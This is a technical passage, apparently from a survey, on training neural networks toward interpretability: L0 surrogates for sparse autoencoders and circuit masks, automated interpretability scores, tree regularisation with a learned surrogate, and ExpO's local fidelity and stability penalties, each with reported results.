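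Rajamanoharan and colleagues prove that, for the thresholds, this straight-through estimator follows the gradient of the expected loss. Each threshold settles where removing a borderline activation would increase the reconstruction error by as much as it reduces the penalty. The encoder and decoder weights get no gradient from the count, so they learn only to reconstruct.

Smoothing the step function can also work. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) starts from a trained SAE and refits its activation function. When the original SAE uses ReLU, the method divides each activation by 0.001 and applies the logistic function, giving a very steep curve, then sums the results to approximate the number of active latents. It penalises the squared relative difference between this sum and a target count. None of the refitted SAEs has over 1% more active latents than its original, and most are within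 1% in either direction, so the smooth count controlled the real one closely.

### TopK and BatchTopK

A simpler approach is to fix the number of active features in advance. The TopK SAE, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) applied to language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keeps the k largest encoder outputs for each token and sets the rest to zero, so L0 equals k by construction. The loss therefore needs no sparsity penalty, which could shrink the activations or be lowered without reducing L0.

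The choice of which latents to keep still has no gradient. Gradient descent updates only the k selected latents, so latents that are never selected are not trained. The usual remedy is to add an auxiliary loss, with a weight of about 1/32, that trains a few hundred of these "dead" latents to reconstruct the error left by the active ones.

A fixed k also uses the same number of latents for every token, whether it is a full stop or a technical term. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, instead keep the n × k largest values across a batch of n tokens. If one token has encoder outputs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, another has 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and k = 2, TopK keeps two from each, while BatchTopK keeps three from the first and one from the second. In their experiments, the number of active latents per token ranged from one to more than 80. After training, they replace the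 batch rule with one threshold shared by all latents, estimated from the smallest values kept in each batch, so the finished SAE is a JumpReLU SAE.

### Reconstruction at equal L0

Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on three layers of Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google. They measured how much worse the model predicted text when the SAE's reconstruction replaced its activations. At equal L0, JumpReLU SAEs consistently beat Gated SAEs, an earlier design that also has thresholds but learns them through an L1 penalty. This comparison is close to a controlled test of the training signal, because a Gated SAE with shared encoder weights computes the same function as a JumpReLU SAE. JumpReLU SAEs matched TopK SAEs or did slightly better.

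Bussmann and colleagues compared SAEs on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B at k = 16, 32 and 64. BatchTopK reconstructed better than TopK on both models. On GPT-2, it also had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU and disturbed the model's predictions less. On Gemma, it had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every k, but disturbed the predictions less only at k = 16.

All these methods need a separate SAE for each sparsity level. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by averaging the reconstruction error over every k from 1 to 128. On Gemma 2 2B, the single SAE matched or beat separately trained JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at each L0 compared. Calculating the error at only every eighth k worked equally well.

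### Masks over a model's components

Researchers also count non-zero values when they look for the parts of a model that produce a particular behaviour. They give each component, such as an attention head or a neuron, a mask value m between 0 and 1. At m = 1 the component works normally. At m = 0 it outputs what it would have produced for a different prompt with a different answer, and values in between mix the two outputs. Researchers try to preserve the behaviour with as few non-zero masks as possible, so the quantity they minimise is again an L0.

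One way to make this count differentiable is to sample the masks. The hard-concrete distribution, which Louizos, Welling and Kingma introduced in 2018 for pruning network weights, starts from a learned score a for each component and a random number u between 0 and 1:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + ln u − ln(1 − u))/β))

m = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1))

Stretching s slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and then clipping it means that m can be exactly 0 or exactly 1. With the usual β of 2/3 and a score of a = 0, m is exactly 0 in about 17% of draws and exactly 1 in another 17%. The probability that m is not zero is about 1/(1 + e^(−(a + 1.6))), which is smooth in a. The sum of these probabilities over all the mask's entries is the expected L0, which training can penalise.

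Annealed sigmoids need no sampling. Each mask value is a logistic function of its score, and the curve gets steeper during training, so the values start out intermediate and end close to 0 or 1. As the values approach 0 or 1, an L1 penalty on them gets closer to the true count. With either method, researchers must choose a penalty strength, and each strength gives a mask of only one size.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, September 2026) removes the penalty. At each training step, the method draws a random budget k and sets the masks to σ(score + c), where σ is the logistic function and c is the constant that makes the masks sum to k. For scores of 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives masks of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Because the same scores have to work for every budget, training produces a ranking of the components that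 researchers can cut off at any size.

Arora and colleagues tested the rankings with hard masks on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a standard set of twelve task-model pairs. The benchmark's main score is the area under a curve that plots how strongly the reduced model prefers the right answer, relative to the full model, as the share of components kept goes from 0.1% to 100%. Arora and colleagues added a compactness score, which uses the reduced model's accuracy and gives small circuits more weight.

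Hard-concrete masks and annealed sigmoids trained at one penalty strength did well on the area score but poorly on compactness, where they scored worse than even the input gradient multiplied by the change in input. Training many masks at different strengths and using the one that fitted each budget improved both scores, but the results were still worse than Matryoshka Attribution's and took about 50 times as much computation. The components selected at different mask sizes were nearly nested, which helps explain why a single ranking loses so little.

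Matryoshka Attribution scored 5.6 on the benchmark's leaderboard, and the runner-up scored 1.95. A circuit that matched the full model's preference at every size would score about 1, so a score of 5.6 means that the reduced models prefer the right answer much more strongly than the full model does. The method is evidently good at finding components that support the answer, but such a score is weaker evidence that the circuit behaves like the model. Arora and colleagues list the score's lack of an upper limit as a flaw. On compactness, their method beat Integrated Gradients for some types of component and came close behind for others.

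### When a low L0 gives the wrong latents

Researchers who compare SAEs at equal L0 assume that the one with lower reconstruction error is better. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026; first posted in 2025) shows that this assumption can fail when L0 is too low.

Suppose that two perpendicular features A and B, each of strength 1, often occur together, and that the SAE may use only one latent per token. A correct latent for A misses B, which leaves a squared error of 1 when both occur. Tilting that latent towards B by 0.1 radians lowers the error when both occur to 0.80 and raises the error when A occurs alone from 0 to only 0.01. This tilt lowers the average error unless A occurs alone more than about 20 times as often as with B, and even then a smaller tilt would lower it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove more generally that when L0 is below the number of features that are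 actually active, the correct set of directions is not even a local minimum of the reconstruction error.

They confirmed this on artificial data with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE trained with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50. One trained with an L0 of 5 mixed correlated features in every latent, yet it had a lower mean squared error (2.73) than the correct directions limited to the same L0 (4.88). A researcher comparing their errors at equal L0 would have rejected the correct directions. An L0 of 18 also caused mixing, although many latents stayed correct. Lowering L0 from 20 to 11 during training still led to the right features, but raising it from 2 to 11 did not.

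Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B and tested how well simple classifiers could detect more than 100 concepts from a few latents. The classifiers performed best at an L0 of about 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of Gemma 2 2B, used the SAE with an L0 closest to 100 at every layer. The best L0 probably varies with the layer and SAE size.

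Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also suggest checking L0 with the average absolute cosine similarity between the decoder's directions, which requires no labelled concepts. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0, because latents that mix the same features point in similar directions. On one layer of Gemma, it was almost flat over a wide range of L0 values, so researchers can use it to rule out an L0 that is far too low but not to find the best one.

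*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a larger test, also found that SAEs can reconstruct well without recovering the true features. It used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features with realistic correlations and hierarchies. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick their latents one at a time, reconstructed best but recovered the features poorly. Matryoshka SAEs, which must also reconstruct from nested subsets of their latents, came closest to the true features, although they reconstructed poorly. Their latents detected the features with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.88, against 0.97 for classifiers trained on labels. JumpReLU and BatchTopK performed almost equally well. L1, despite its shrinkage, recovered the feature directions best when the features varied widely in strength.

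### Automated interpretability scores

Researchers want latents to be sparse because they hope sparse latents will have meanings people can understand. They usually test this with an automated interpretability score. One language model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a description of it. A second uses the description to predict which unseen passages will activate the latent, and the score is the share it gets right. Some older versions correlate predicted and actual activation strengths. Neither version is practical to differentiate, so L0 and reconstruction error serve as surrogates for the score during training.

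Switching from L1 to better surrogates did not obviously make latents easier to understand. In a study by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, five people rated 405 latents and found those from JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs similarly interpretable. L0 itself made more difference in tests by Balagansky and colleagues, whose TopK and BatchTopK SAEs had lower automated interpretability scores at k = 128 than at k = 32. The SAE they trained on every k scored almost the same at both values.

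The score is fairly repeatable. *C²R* (2026) reports that its judging model agreed with people 97.3% of the time. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored one SAE five times and found a mean of 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. But when he trained four similar variants of one architecture, each with three random seeds, differences between seeds and training checkpoints obscured those between variants. He could not test the score against known features, because artificial features have no meaning to describe.

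A high score may not reflect anything the SAE or the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder stays frozen at random values. According to Chanin's summary, these random baselines matched trained SAEs on automated interpretability. When classifiers used five latents to detect a concept, the frozen versions were only 3% to 8% behind. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had found much lower scores for a random SAE, but theirs was entirely untrained, and they scored it by correlation. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, describes experiments that randomised the language model instead of the SAE and produced similar average scores in several settings.

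A better score may also bring no practical benefit. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests a change to SAE training that routes one dominant direction of the activations around the SAE. For the most important latents, automated scores clearly rose on five of eight models, rose slightly on one and fell on two. But the accuracy of classifiers built on the latents, averaged over four tasks, changed by less than one percentage point on every model.

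Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested usefulness for steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the model's activations to make it write about a concept. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, with five architectures and six levels of L0. A judging model rated the steered text for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. Kendall's rank correlation between interpretability and steering was 0.298, which means that the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs. The link weakened as L0 rose:

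| Approximate L0 | Rank correlation between interpretability and steering |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 80 | 0.35 |
| 160 | 0.18 |
| 320 | 0.18 |
| 520 | −0.22 |
| 820 | −0.05 |

Each row covers only 15 SAEs, and only the correlation at an L0 of 50 is clearly different from zero.

Wang and colleagues suspected that many latents are easy to describe but have little effect on what the model writes. They therefore selected latents by how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence in its next token. This improved steering scores by about 53% over the best earlier selection method. Among the selected latents, the correlation between interpretability and steering was about zero.

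## Predicting decision-tree length with a second network

Like automated interpretability scores, an older measure of explainability has no simple formula to smooth. It measures how easily a person could work through a model's decisions by hand. A person can easily follow a small decision tree, answering yes-or-no questions about the input, such as whether a patient's breathing rate is above 25, until they reach a prediction. Nobody can do the same with a neural network that has thousands of weights. In *Beyond Sparsity*, Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) therefore trained networks so that a small tree could imitate them, a method they call tree regularisation.

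### Average path length

To score a network, Wu and colleagues run it on a set of reference examples and round each predicted probability to yes or no. They fit a decision tree that reproduces these answers, count the questions the tree asks about each example, and take the average:

Ω(W) = (1/N) Σₙ (number of questions the tree asks about example n)

W is the full list of the network's weights, and the tree depends on W through the network's answers. Wu and colleagues preferred this average to the total number of questions in the tree, because the total would penalise a tree that handles most cases quickly but needs a long branch for a few unusual ones.

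Suppose a network predicts high risk for the five oldest of ten patients. A tree can reproduce these predictions with one question about age, so the average path length is 1. If training raises the youngest patient's predicted risk from 0.10 to 0.49, the rounded predictions stay the same, and so does the tree. Once the risk passes 0.50, the tree needs a second question for the five younger patients, and the average path length jumps to 1.5. Its gradient is zero on both sides of the jump. The tree-fitting algorithm also causes jumps, because it picks each question by comparing many candidates and keeping the best.

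### Training on a predicted length

Wu and colleagues get a gradient by training a second network, the surrogate, to predict the path length:

1. As the main network trains, they save its weights at each step, fit a tree to each saved version and record the true path length.
2. They train the surrogate to predict the path length from the weights, minimising the squared error.
3. They add λ times the predicted length to the main network's loss. Backpropagation through the surrogate shows how each weight affects the prediction.
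4. They retrain the surrogate at intervals, using recent versions of the main network.

The surrogate had one hidden layer of 25 units and was typically trained on 50 examples for artificial tasks and 100 for real ones.

To check the predictions, Wu and colleagues plotted them against the true path lengths during training on two artificial tasks, a two-dimensional classification problem and a synthetic time series. The curves stay close together, but the paper gives no error or correlation. A surrogate with 100 hidden units did worse than one with 25, because its predictions were extremely good for a few iterations and then quickly deteriorated.

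A surrogate can match the lengths in its training data and still have the wrong slope in other directions, so accurate predictions don't guarantee a useful gradient. A fall in the true length as the penalty gets stronger is better evidence. The table shows this fall for a network that predicts five outcomes from hourly records of intensive-care patients with sepsis. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

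| Model | True path length, summed over five outcomes | AUC for needing a ventilator |
|---|---|---|
| Network, no tree penalty | 94.2 | 0.878 |
| Network, λ = 70 | 61.0 | 0.881 |
| Network, λ = 2,000 | 48.2 | 0.834 |
| Network, λ = 5,000 | 26.1 | 0.675 |
| Network, λ = 8,000 | 13.4 | 0.503 |
| Decision tree trained on the data | 76.2 | 0.851 |
| Logistic regression | 32.5 | 0.824 |

A moderate penalty cut the path length by a third without lowering AUC, but the strongest penalty produced a network that performed no better than chance.

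### Accuracy at equal path length

Wu and colleagues compared tree regularisation with L1 and L2 penalties on the weights (L2 penalises their squares). For each method they trained networks at many penalty strengths and plotted AUC on held-out data against path length. On the synthetic time series, tree regularisation reached an AUC of about 0.9 with a path length of 10, while the L1 and L2 networks needed more than 25. The gains on real tasks were smaller and appeared only at certain lengths:

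| Task | Path lengths | AUC gain over L1 and L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis outcomes | 2–10 | 0.05–0.10 |
| Recognising consonants such as "b" and "g" in speech | 20–30 | 0.05–0.10 |
| Low immune-cell count in HIV patients | 10–15 | 0.03–0.15 |
| HIV patients' failure to take medication | 19–25 | 0.03–0.05 |

Strong L1 and L2 penalties push a network towards a straight decision boundary. If the boundary is diagonal, a tree needs many questions to approximate it with a staircase, because each question concerns only one feature. Tree regularisation instead produces boundaries that run parallel to the axes.

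L1 and L2 are weak baselines, however, because neither is designed to produce short trees. In the sepsis results, logistic regression predicted ventilation with an AUC of 0.824 at a total path length of 32.5. The tree-regularised networks on either side of that length scored 0.675 and 0.834, so the neural network had no clear advantage at that length.

The fitted tree also only approximates the network. The two agreed on 81% to 93% of test examples, depending on the task, so a doctor who followed the tree correctly would still get a different answer from the network's in 7% to 19% of cases.

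### Weights the surrogate has not seen

The penalty pushes the weights towards values that give a low predicted length. The prediction may be low because the tree is short or because the surrogate is wrong, and the gradient does not distinguish the two cases. Training can therefore move the weights to where the surrogate underestimates the tree's length. These errors are most likely far from the examples the surrogate was trained on.

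When a network has many weights, almost all possible weight settings are far from the surrogate's training examples. The sepsis network in the table has 41,400 weights. A hundred examples span at most 99 dimensions, so they contain no information about how path length changes along the remaining 41,300 or so. A surrogate with 25 hidden units also needs over a million weights to take in 41,400 inputs.

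In 2017 Wu and colleagues addressed the shortage of examples early in training by training extra networks without the penalty, from different random starting points. They added those networks' weights to the surrogate's data, along with entirely random weight vectors. Later in training, the oldest examples no longer resemble the current network, so they kept only a recent window and, on the real tasks, retrained the surrogate every 25 epochs (passes through the data). If the weights have moved to a region where the surrogate wrongly predicts short trees, retraining corrects the mistake afterwards, because the new examples include those weights with their true, longer tree lengths.

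Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues later dropped their random weights and restarts, writing in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019) that these had added "more noise than signal". They instead used random mixtures of recent weight vectors, such as 0.5w₁ + 0.3w₂ + 0.2w₃, and fitted a tree to each mixture to get its true length. The surrogate's mean squared error fell from 0.069 to 0.015, and its largest from 0.987 to 0.298. But mixtures always lie between weights the surrogate already has, so they add no new directions, and the next training step may leave the area they cover. The surrogate therefore still needs frequent retraining, which happened every 50 weight updates in most of these later experiments.

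Some of the error came from the tree-fitting software, which considers features at random and can return trees of different lengths for the same network. Fixing the random seed reduced the mean squared error from 0.116 to 0.024. Wu and colleagues also pruned branches that did not affect accuracy on separate data, since a tree can always grow longer without changing its predictions.

The learning rate remained a problem. If it was too high, each step changed the decision boundary so much that the true length swung between high and low values, and the surrogate in effect memorised the last epoch. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues concede in *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) that even a single surrogate had been very sensitive to such settings and that repeated runs often found different solutions. The 2017 paper had called the procedure robust, partly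 because seven of ten runs on the synthetic time series gave trees with the same structure.

Two alternatives, estimating gradients by small perturbations and using a gradient-free search algorithm, did no better because they either took far too much computation or got stuck in poor solutions. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) warns that the extra network probably means long training times and cumbersome tuning, and points to a penalty called L1-orthogonal regularisation that avoids the extra network. Anyone can fit a tree to the finished network and measure its true length, so a bad surrogate wastes training time but need not produce a false result.

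### One tree for each region

A single tree may be a poor summary of a model that treats different groups differently. If doctors follow one set of rules for patients who have had surgery and another for everyone else, a tree that covers all patients must either contain both sets or get some patients wrong. Penalising the tree's average length can also make a network give everyone in a small group the same answer, because this shortens the tree with little loss of overall accuracy.

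Regional tree regularisation divides the inputs into groups that experts choose in advance, such as three levels of organ failure. For each group, it fits a separate tree to the network's outputs and trains a separate surrogate.

The regions' tree lengths are hard to combine into one penalty. When Wu and colleagues penalised their sum, some regions collapsed to a single answer while others stayed complex. Penalising only the longest tree prevented this, but the trees of two regions could then take turns growing and shrinking, and training took about nine times as many epochs. Their solution was SparseMax, which subtracts the same amount from every length, sets negative results to zero, and chooses the amount so that the results add up to 1. Lengths of 5.0, 4.6 and 2.0 become weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, so only the two complex regions are penalised.

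They tested these options on an artificial problem with five regions, 250 noisy training points and a much larger test set:

| Penalty | Test accuracy | Average path length within regions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 17.9 |
| L2 | 85.5% | 16.1 |
| One tree for all inputs | 84.5% | 6.3 |
| Regional, sum | 91.7% | 10.1 |
| Regional, longest only | 92.9% | 8.1 |
| Regional, SparseMax | 93.1% | 8.2 |

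The regional methods had an advantage here, because they were given the locations where the true rule changed. On four public datasets, where a clustering algorithm chose the regions, they still gave the best accuracy at short path lengths on test data. Giving the single-tree method each example's region number as an extra feature did not help it. However, the comparison measured path length within regions, which only the regional methods optimize during training.

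### Path length and human performance

Wu and colleagues asked clinicians to comment on their trees, but did not measure whether people could follow them faster or more accurately. A sepsis specialist found it sensible that the ventilation tree used measures of breathing, and noticed that the mortality tree gave some young patients without organ failure a high risk of death. An HIV specialist compared a tree from a regionally regularised network with one trained directly on the same patients, and preferred the first because its questions captured more about the virus's genetics. These comments suggest that the trees are useful for finding errors, but do not suggest that shorter paths make them more useful for this.

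Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, came closest to testing path length. They asked 1,000 people to work out a model's answer by hand and analysed the 930 who passed a check and said they had tried. For decision trees, 77% got the right answer, compared with 64% for logistic regression and 60% for a very small neural network. They also counted the operations in each calculation; each extra question in a tree adds three. As the count rose, people took longer on the trees and made more mistakes. This supports path length as a target, although the datasets were artificial and had at most five features.

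Length may affect accuracy less in other formats. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) used sets of logical rules and varied the size of the explanations, the number of new concepts and the repetition of terms. According to Slack and colleagues' summary of this research, more complex explanations slowed people down but had no significant effect on accuracy.

Path length can also disagree with other measures of simplicity. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, trained 500 accurate decision trees per dataset and searched for the ones people could follow fastest, using only the response times of a group of machine-learning researchers. On mushroom data the search settled on a tree with the shortest paths and fewest nodes, but on census data it settled on one that used the fewest features. Simulations with four such measures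 showed that the best tree by one measure could rank poorly by another. On the census data, even a perfect surrogate for path length would therefore have optimized the wrong measure.

### Later work on learned and computed scores

Few later papers seem to predict a complexity score from a network's weights. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024) do so in *An Interpretable Power System Transient Stability Assessment Method with Expert Guiding Neural-Regression-Tree*, for networks that predict whether a power grid will stay stable after a fault. They penalize a surrogate for average tree depth and let the tree split on combinations of features taken from the physics of power grids, so that it can imitate a more complex network without growing as deep. In their example without the penalty, the network was 97.3% accurate, but its tree agreed with it on only 76.1% of cases.

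More recent work on vision models computes interpretability from the model's internal features instead of training a second network to predict it from the weights. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) scores features on properties such as how clearly the images that activate them share a theme. It reports correlations above 0.74 between these scores and human judgements, and uses the scores to choose training settings such as the strength of a sparsity penalty. Computing each score from the model itself avoids drift, but the settings are then chosen by comparing trained models instead of by following a gradient.

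*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) measures how well people understand the features of vision models and looks for properties that predict it. Across six models and more than 15,000 responses, people understood features better when the features responded to a small area of the image and when the model's broad categories matched human ones. The study proposes both properties as training objectives. Unlike path length, both already have support from human data, but that support is a correlation across six models and does not show that training for either property would make a model easier to understand.

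## Training for local fidelity and stability

A decision tree that imitates a whole network gets long when the network is complicated. It is easier to fit a linear model only to the network's behaviour near one input, as explainers such as LIME do, but the fit can still be poor if the network is strongly nonlinear there. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues, 2019) therefore introduced ExpO (explanation-based optimisation), which trains networks to behave almost linearly around each input so that a linear explanation describes them well.

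### Two scores for a local explanation

Neighbourhood fidelity is the average squared gap between the network f and the local approximation g, taken over inputs x′ near x:

F(x) = E[(g(x′) − f(x′))²]

Lower values are better, despite the measure's name. Some papers measure the gap only at x itself, which is a weaker test because a line can pass exactly through f(x) and be wrong everywhere else. Averaging over the neighbourhood can also mislead. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) shows that an explanation can be accurate on average but wrong on the inputs that share the feature values it highlights, which are the ones a reader is likely to have in mind.

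Stability compares the attribution φ(x) with the attributions at nearby inputs, and again lower is better:

S(x) = E[‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖²]

Plumb and colleagues use fidelity for features that people can imagine changing, such as income. They use stability for images, because a small change to one pixel means nothing to a person.

Neither score involves counting or ranking, so the main obstacle to training on them is the amount of computation required. Training would have to repeat LIME's sampling and fitting for every example at every step, and measuring stability requires a further explanation for every neighbour. Some explainers also contain non-differentiable steps.

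### The ExpO penalties

The fidelity penalty replaces the explainer with a quick fit of its own:

1. Draw m random points near the training example x.
2. Run the network on each of them.
3. Fit a linear model to the outputs by ordinary least squares.
4. Add the mean squared residual, times a constant γ, to the training loss.

For fixed sample points, the fitted coefficients are a linear function of the network's outputs, so backpropagation can go through the fit without the second derivatives that gradient attributions require.

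This penalty approximates the error of LIME's explanation but can understate it. LIME weights its samples by distance and may restrict the number of features, while the penalty uses least squares, which finds the linear explanation with the smallest error on its own samples. The penalty is therefore a lower bound on LIME's error on those samples. A low penalty doesn't guarantee a good LIME explanation, so researchers have to check LIME's actual explanation.

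The number of samples also has to grow with the number of features. With 100 coefficients and 100 samples, the fit passes through every point and the penalty is zero however curved the network is. The compute needed for the penalty therefore grows with the cube of the number of features. Plumb and colleagues also propose 1D-Fidelity, which needs less compute because it varies one randomly chosen feature and penalises departures from a straight line along it. The compute it needs does not depend on the number of features, but it cannot detect some interactions. For example, the function x₁x₂ is linear in each feature separately, so it receives no penalty even though no single linear model describes it.

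The stability penalty leaves out the explanation altogether. It draws neighbours and averages (f(x′) − f(x))², the squared change in the network's output.

The two penalties differ even for a function of one input, such as f(x) = x² at x = 1, with neighbours at 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The best line has a slope of 2, the fidelity penalty is 0.014 and the stability penalty is 0.71. If the network learned the straight line 2x − 1, its explanation would be the same everywhere and the fidelity penalty would fall to zero. The stability penalty would fall only to 0.67, because it mostly measures the slope. The stability penalty can also miss real instability. The function 0.001 sin(1000x) never changes by more than 0.002, but its slope varies between −1 and 1. Penalising output changes is therefore a reasonable way to get stable explanations only if the network has no such small, rapid oscillations.

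### Training, testing and explaining in different neighbourhoods

Plumb and colleagues drew neighbours from a wider region in training (σ = 0.5) than in testing (σ = 0.1) and left LIME's own sampling at its default. On house-price data, the wide training neighbourhood generally gave the lowest LIME error, even though it did not match the one used in testing. The one-input example may show why. Narrowing the neighbours to 0.9, 1 and 1.1 reduces the fidelity penalty for x² from 0.014 to about 0.00002, so the same curvature produces almost no signal.

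They also tested a second explainer, MAPLE, which learns from the data which training examples count as neighbours. Its neighbourhood cannot be set to match the one used in training, so it is a harder test of whether the gains carry over.

### Results by dataset

The table gives average LIME scores on test data from seven public regression datasets, over 20 runs.

| Dataset | Fidelity error, no penalty | Fidelity penalty | 1D-Fidelity | Instability, no penalty | Fidelity penalty |
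|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| autompgs | 0.041 | 0.011 | 0.029 | 0.0011 | 0.0001 |
| communities | 0.110 | 0.079 | 0.080 | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| day | 0.0012 | 0.00004 | 0.0010 | 0.00015 | 0.000004 |
| housing | 0.140 | 0.057 | 0.064 | 0.0047 | 0.0012 |
| music | 0.112 | 0.066 | 0.080 | 0.0110 | 0.0023 |
| winequality-red | 0.033 | 0.0025 | 0.0029 | 0.0013 | 0.00007 |
| MSD | 0.117 | 0.029 | 0.058 | 0.0368 | 0.0017 |

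The fidelity penalty cut the fidelity error by between 28% and 97%, with little change in prediction error on most datasets. On the housing data, explanations of the network trained without the penalty were as far from its predictions as those predictions were from the true prices (a mean squared error of 0.14 in both cases). On a medical dataset for predicting deaths in hospital, the penalty reduced the error of LIME's explanations for the positive class from 0.182 to 0.051, and accuracy was 83.4%, compared with 83.0% without it. 1D-Fidelity reduced the error to 0.085 and lowered accuracy by one percentage point.

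Instability fell by about three quarters or more on every regression dataset, although the penalty targeted only fidelity. This makes sense because, if a network is nearly linear over a wide region, two nearby inputs have almost the same best-fitting line and therefore almost the same explanation.

The results for MAPLE are stronger evidence of transfer. Its fidelity error fell on all six datasets where Plumb and colleagues ran it, for instance from 0.066 to 0.033 on housing. Its stability improved on five of the six. The exception was "day", where the target is almost linear in the inputs and every error is tiny.

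Ordinary penalties on the network's weights barely helped, except again on "day", where both L1 and L2 penalties cut LIME's fidelity error by more than 80%. On housing, L1 reduced the error from 0.14 to 0.13 and L2 reduced it to 0.12. On the wine data, L2 raised the error from 0.033 to 0.047.

Plumb and colleagues tested the stability penalty once, on images of handwritten digits. The instability of the input gradients, S, fell from 6.94 to 0.0008, and accuracy stayed at 99%. But S depends on the size of the gradients, and the penalty directly favors small ones. Dividing every gradient by 93 would lower S by the same amount without changing which pixels stand out. In some examples the new maps do concentrate on particular pen strokes, but S alone can't show how much of the drop came from that change and how much from smaller gradients.

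### The user study

Plumb and colleagues then tested whether training with ExpO made explanations more useful to people, a test that is rare in work on explanation training. They recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed them two house-price models side by side, one trained normally and one with ExpO. Starting from the same house for both models, participants changed one feature at a time by a fixed amount to bring each model's predicted price into a target range. After every change, they saw the new price and a new explanation showing how much each possible change should move the price.

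The interface hid feature names so participants couldn't rely on their knowledge of houses. It also removed minus signs, so pressing "+" should always raise the price. Each person played five rounds, and the researchers randomised which model appeared as Condition A. They excluded six people who had taken an extreme number of steps in at least one round, probably by clicking at random, which left 54.

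| Measure | ExpO model | Normal model | No preference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps to reach the target | 8.00 | 11.45 | – | 0.001 |
| People who found its explanations more useful | 28 | 11 | 15 | 0.012 |
| People who said it better matched their expectations | 26 | 11 | 17 | 0.042 |

A simple software agent also needed fewer steps with the ExpO model. The agent favoured the feature whose predicted effect was closest to the remaining distance, with some randomness to keep it out of loops. It did not learn between rounds, so practice cannot explain the ExpO model's advantage. Most of the people who preferred the normal model said it got them to the target range faster. Plumb and colleagues suspect that the price sometimes jumped into the range by luck because the normal model's explanations were unreliable.

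This is good evidence that better fidelity helped with this task, but the task closely matches what fidelity measures. Participants needed to know how a fixed change in one feature would affect the output, and fidelity measures how well an explanation predicts that. The study also used only one dataset and one pair of models. Because ExpO made the explanations both more accurate and more stable, the study doesn't show which improvement helped participants.

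### Reporting the score that training optimised

Two of the four NeurIPS reviewers of *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2020) objected that ExpO optimises fidelity and stability, so better scores on those measures are unsurprising and are weak evidence of better interpretability. One of the two asked for other measures and for a user study comparing ExpO with other methods. A third reviewer liked the user study but would have preferred preregistered hypotheses.

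In their published NeurIPS reply, Plumb and colleagues said that they had measured the scores at points where training had applied no penalty. They added that they had trained only for fidelity in the main experiments, so better stability was not guaranteed. They also thought it inconsistent to dismiss the scores as evidence and then call the user study's outcome unsurprising because the scores had improved. NeurIPS accepted the paper despite the objection, and its summary of the reviews praised the experiments and gave lack of novelty as the main concern.

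The test results on unseen data answer the doubt about transfer. Plumb and colleagues also give a bound under which, with probability 1 − δ, the expected penalty on a new input exceeds the average over n training inputs by at most C√(ln(1/δ)/2n), where C limits how much the network's output varies within a neighbourhood. The test results are better evidence because the bound has no term for the network's flexibility. Neither the bound nor the test results address validity, which was the reviewers' main concern, and the gain in stability follows largely from the near-linearity that training imposed. In the reply, only the user study addresses validity directly.

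Results on scores that ExpO does not target have been mixed at best. In *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers*, Yoshikawa and Iwata (2023) found that versions of both penalties adapted to images did not suit the insertion and deletion scores. Plumb and colleagues noticed that ExpO's explanations tended to rely on fewer features, but *Improving Decision Sparsity* (2024) reports that logistic regressions and small neural networks trained with the two fidelity penalties did not have sparse explanations. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) compares several other ways of training image networks on their explanations. A removal-based fidelity score improved for some combinations of network, dataset and explainer, but no training method was consistently best.

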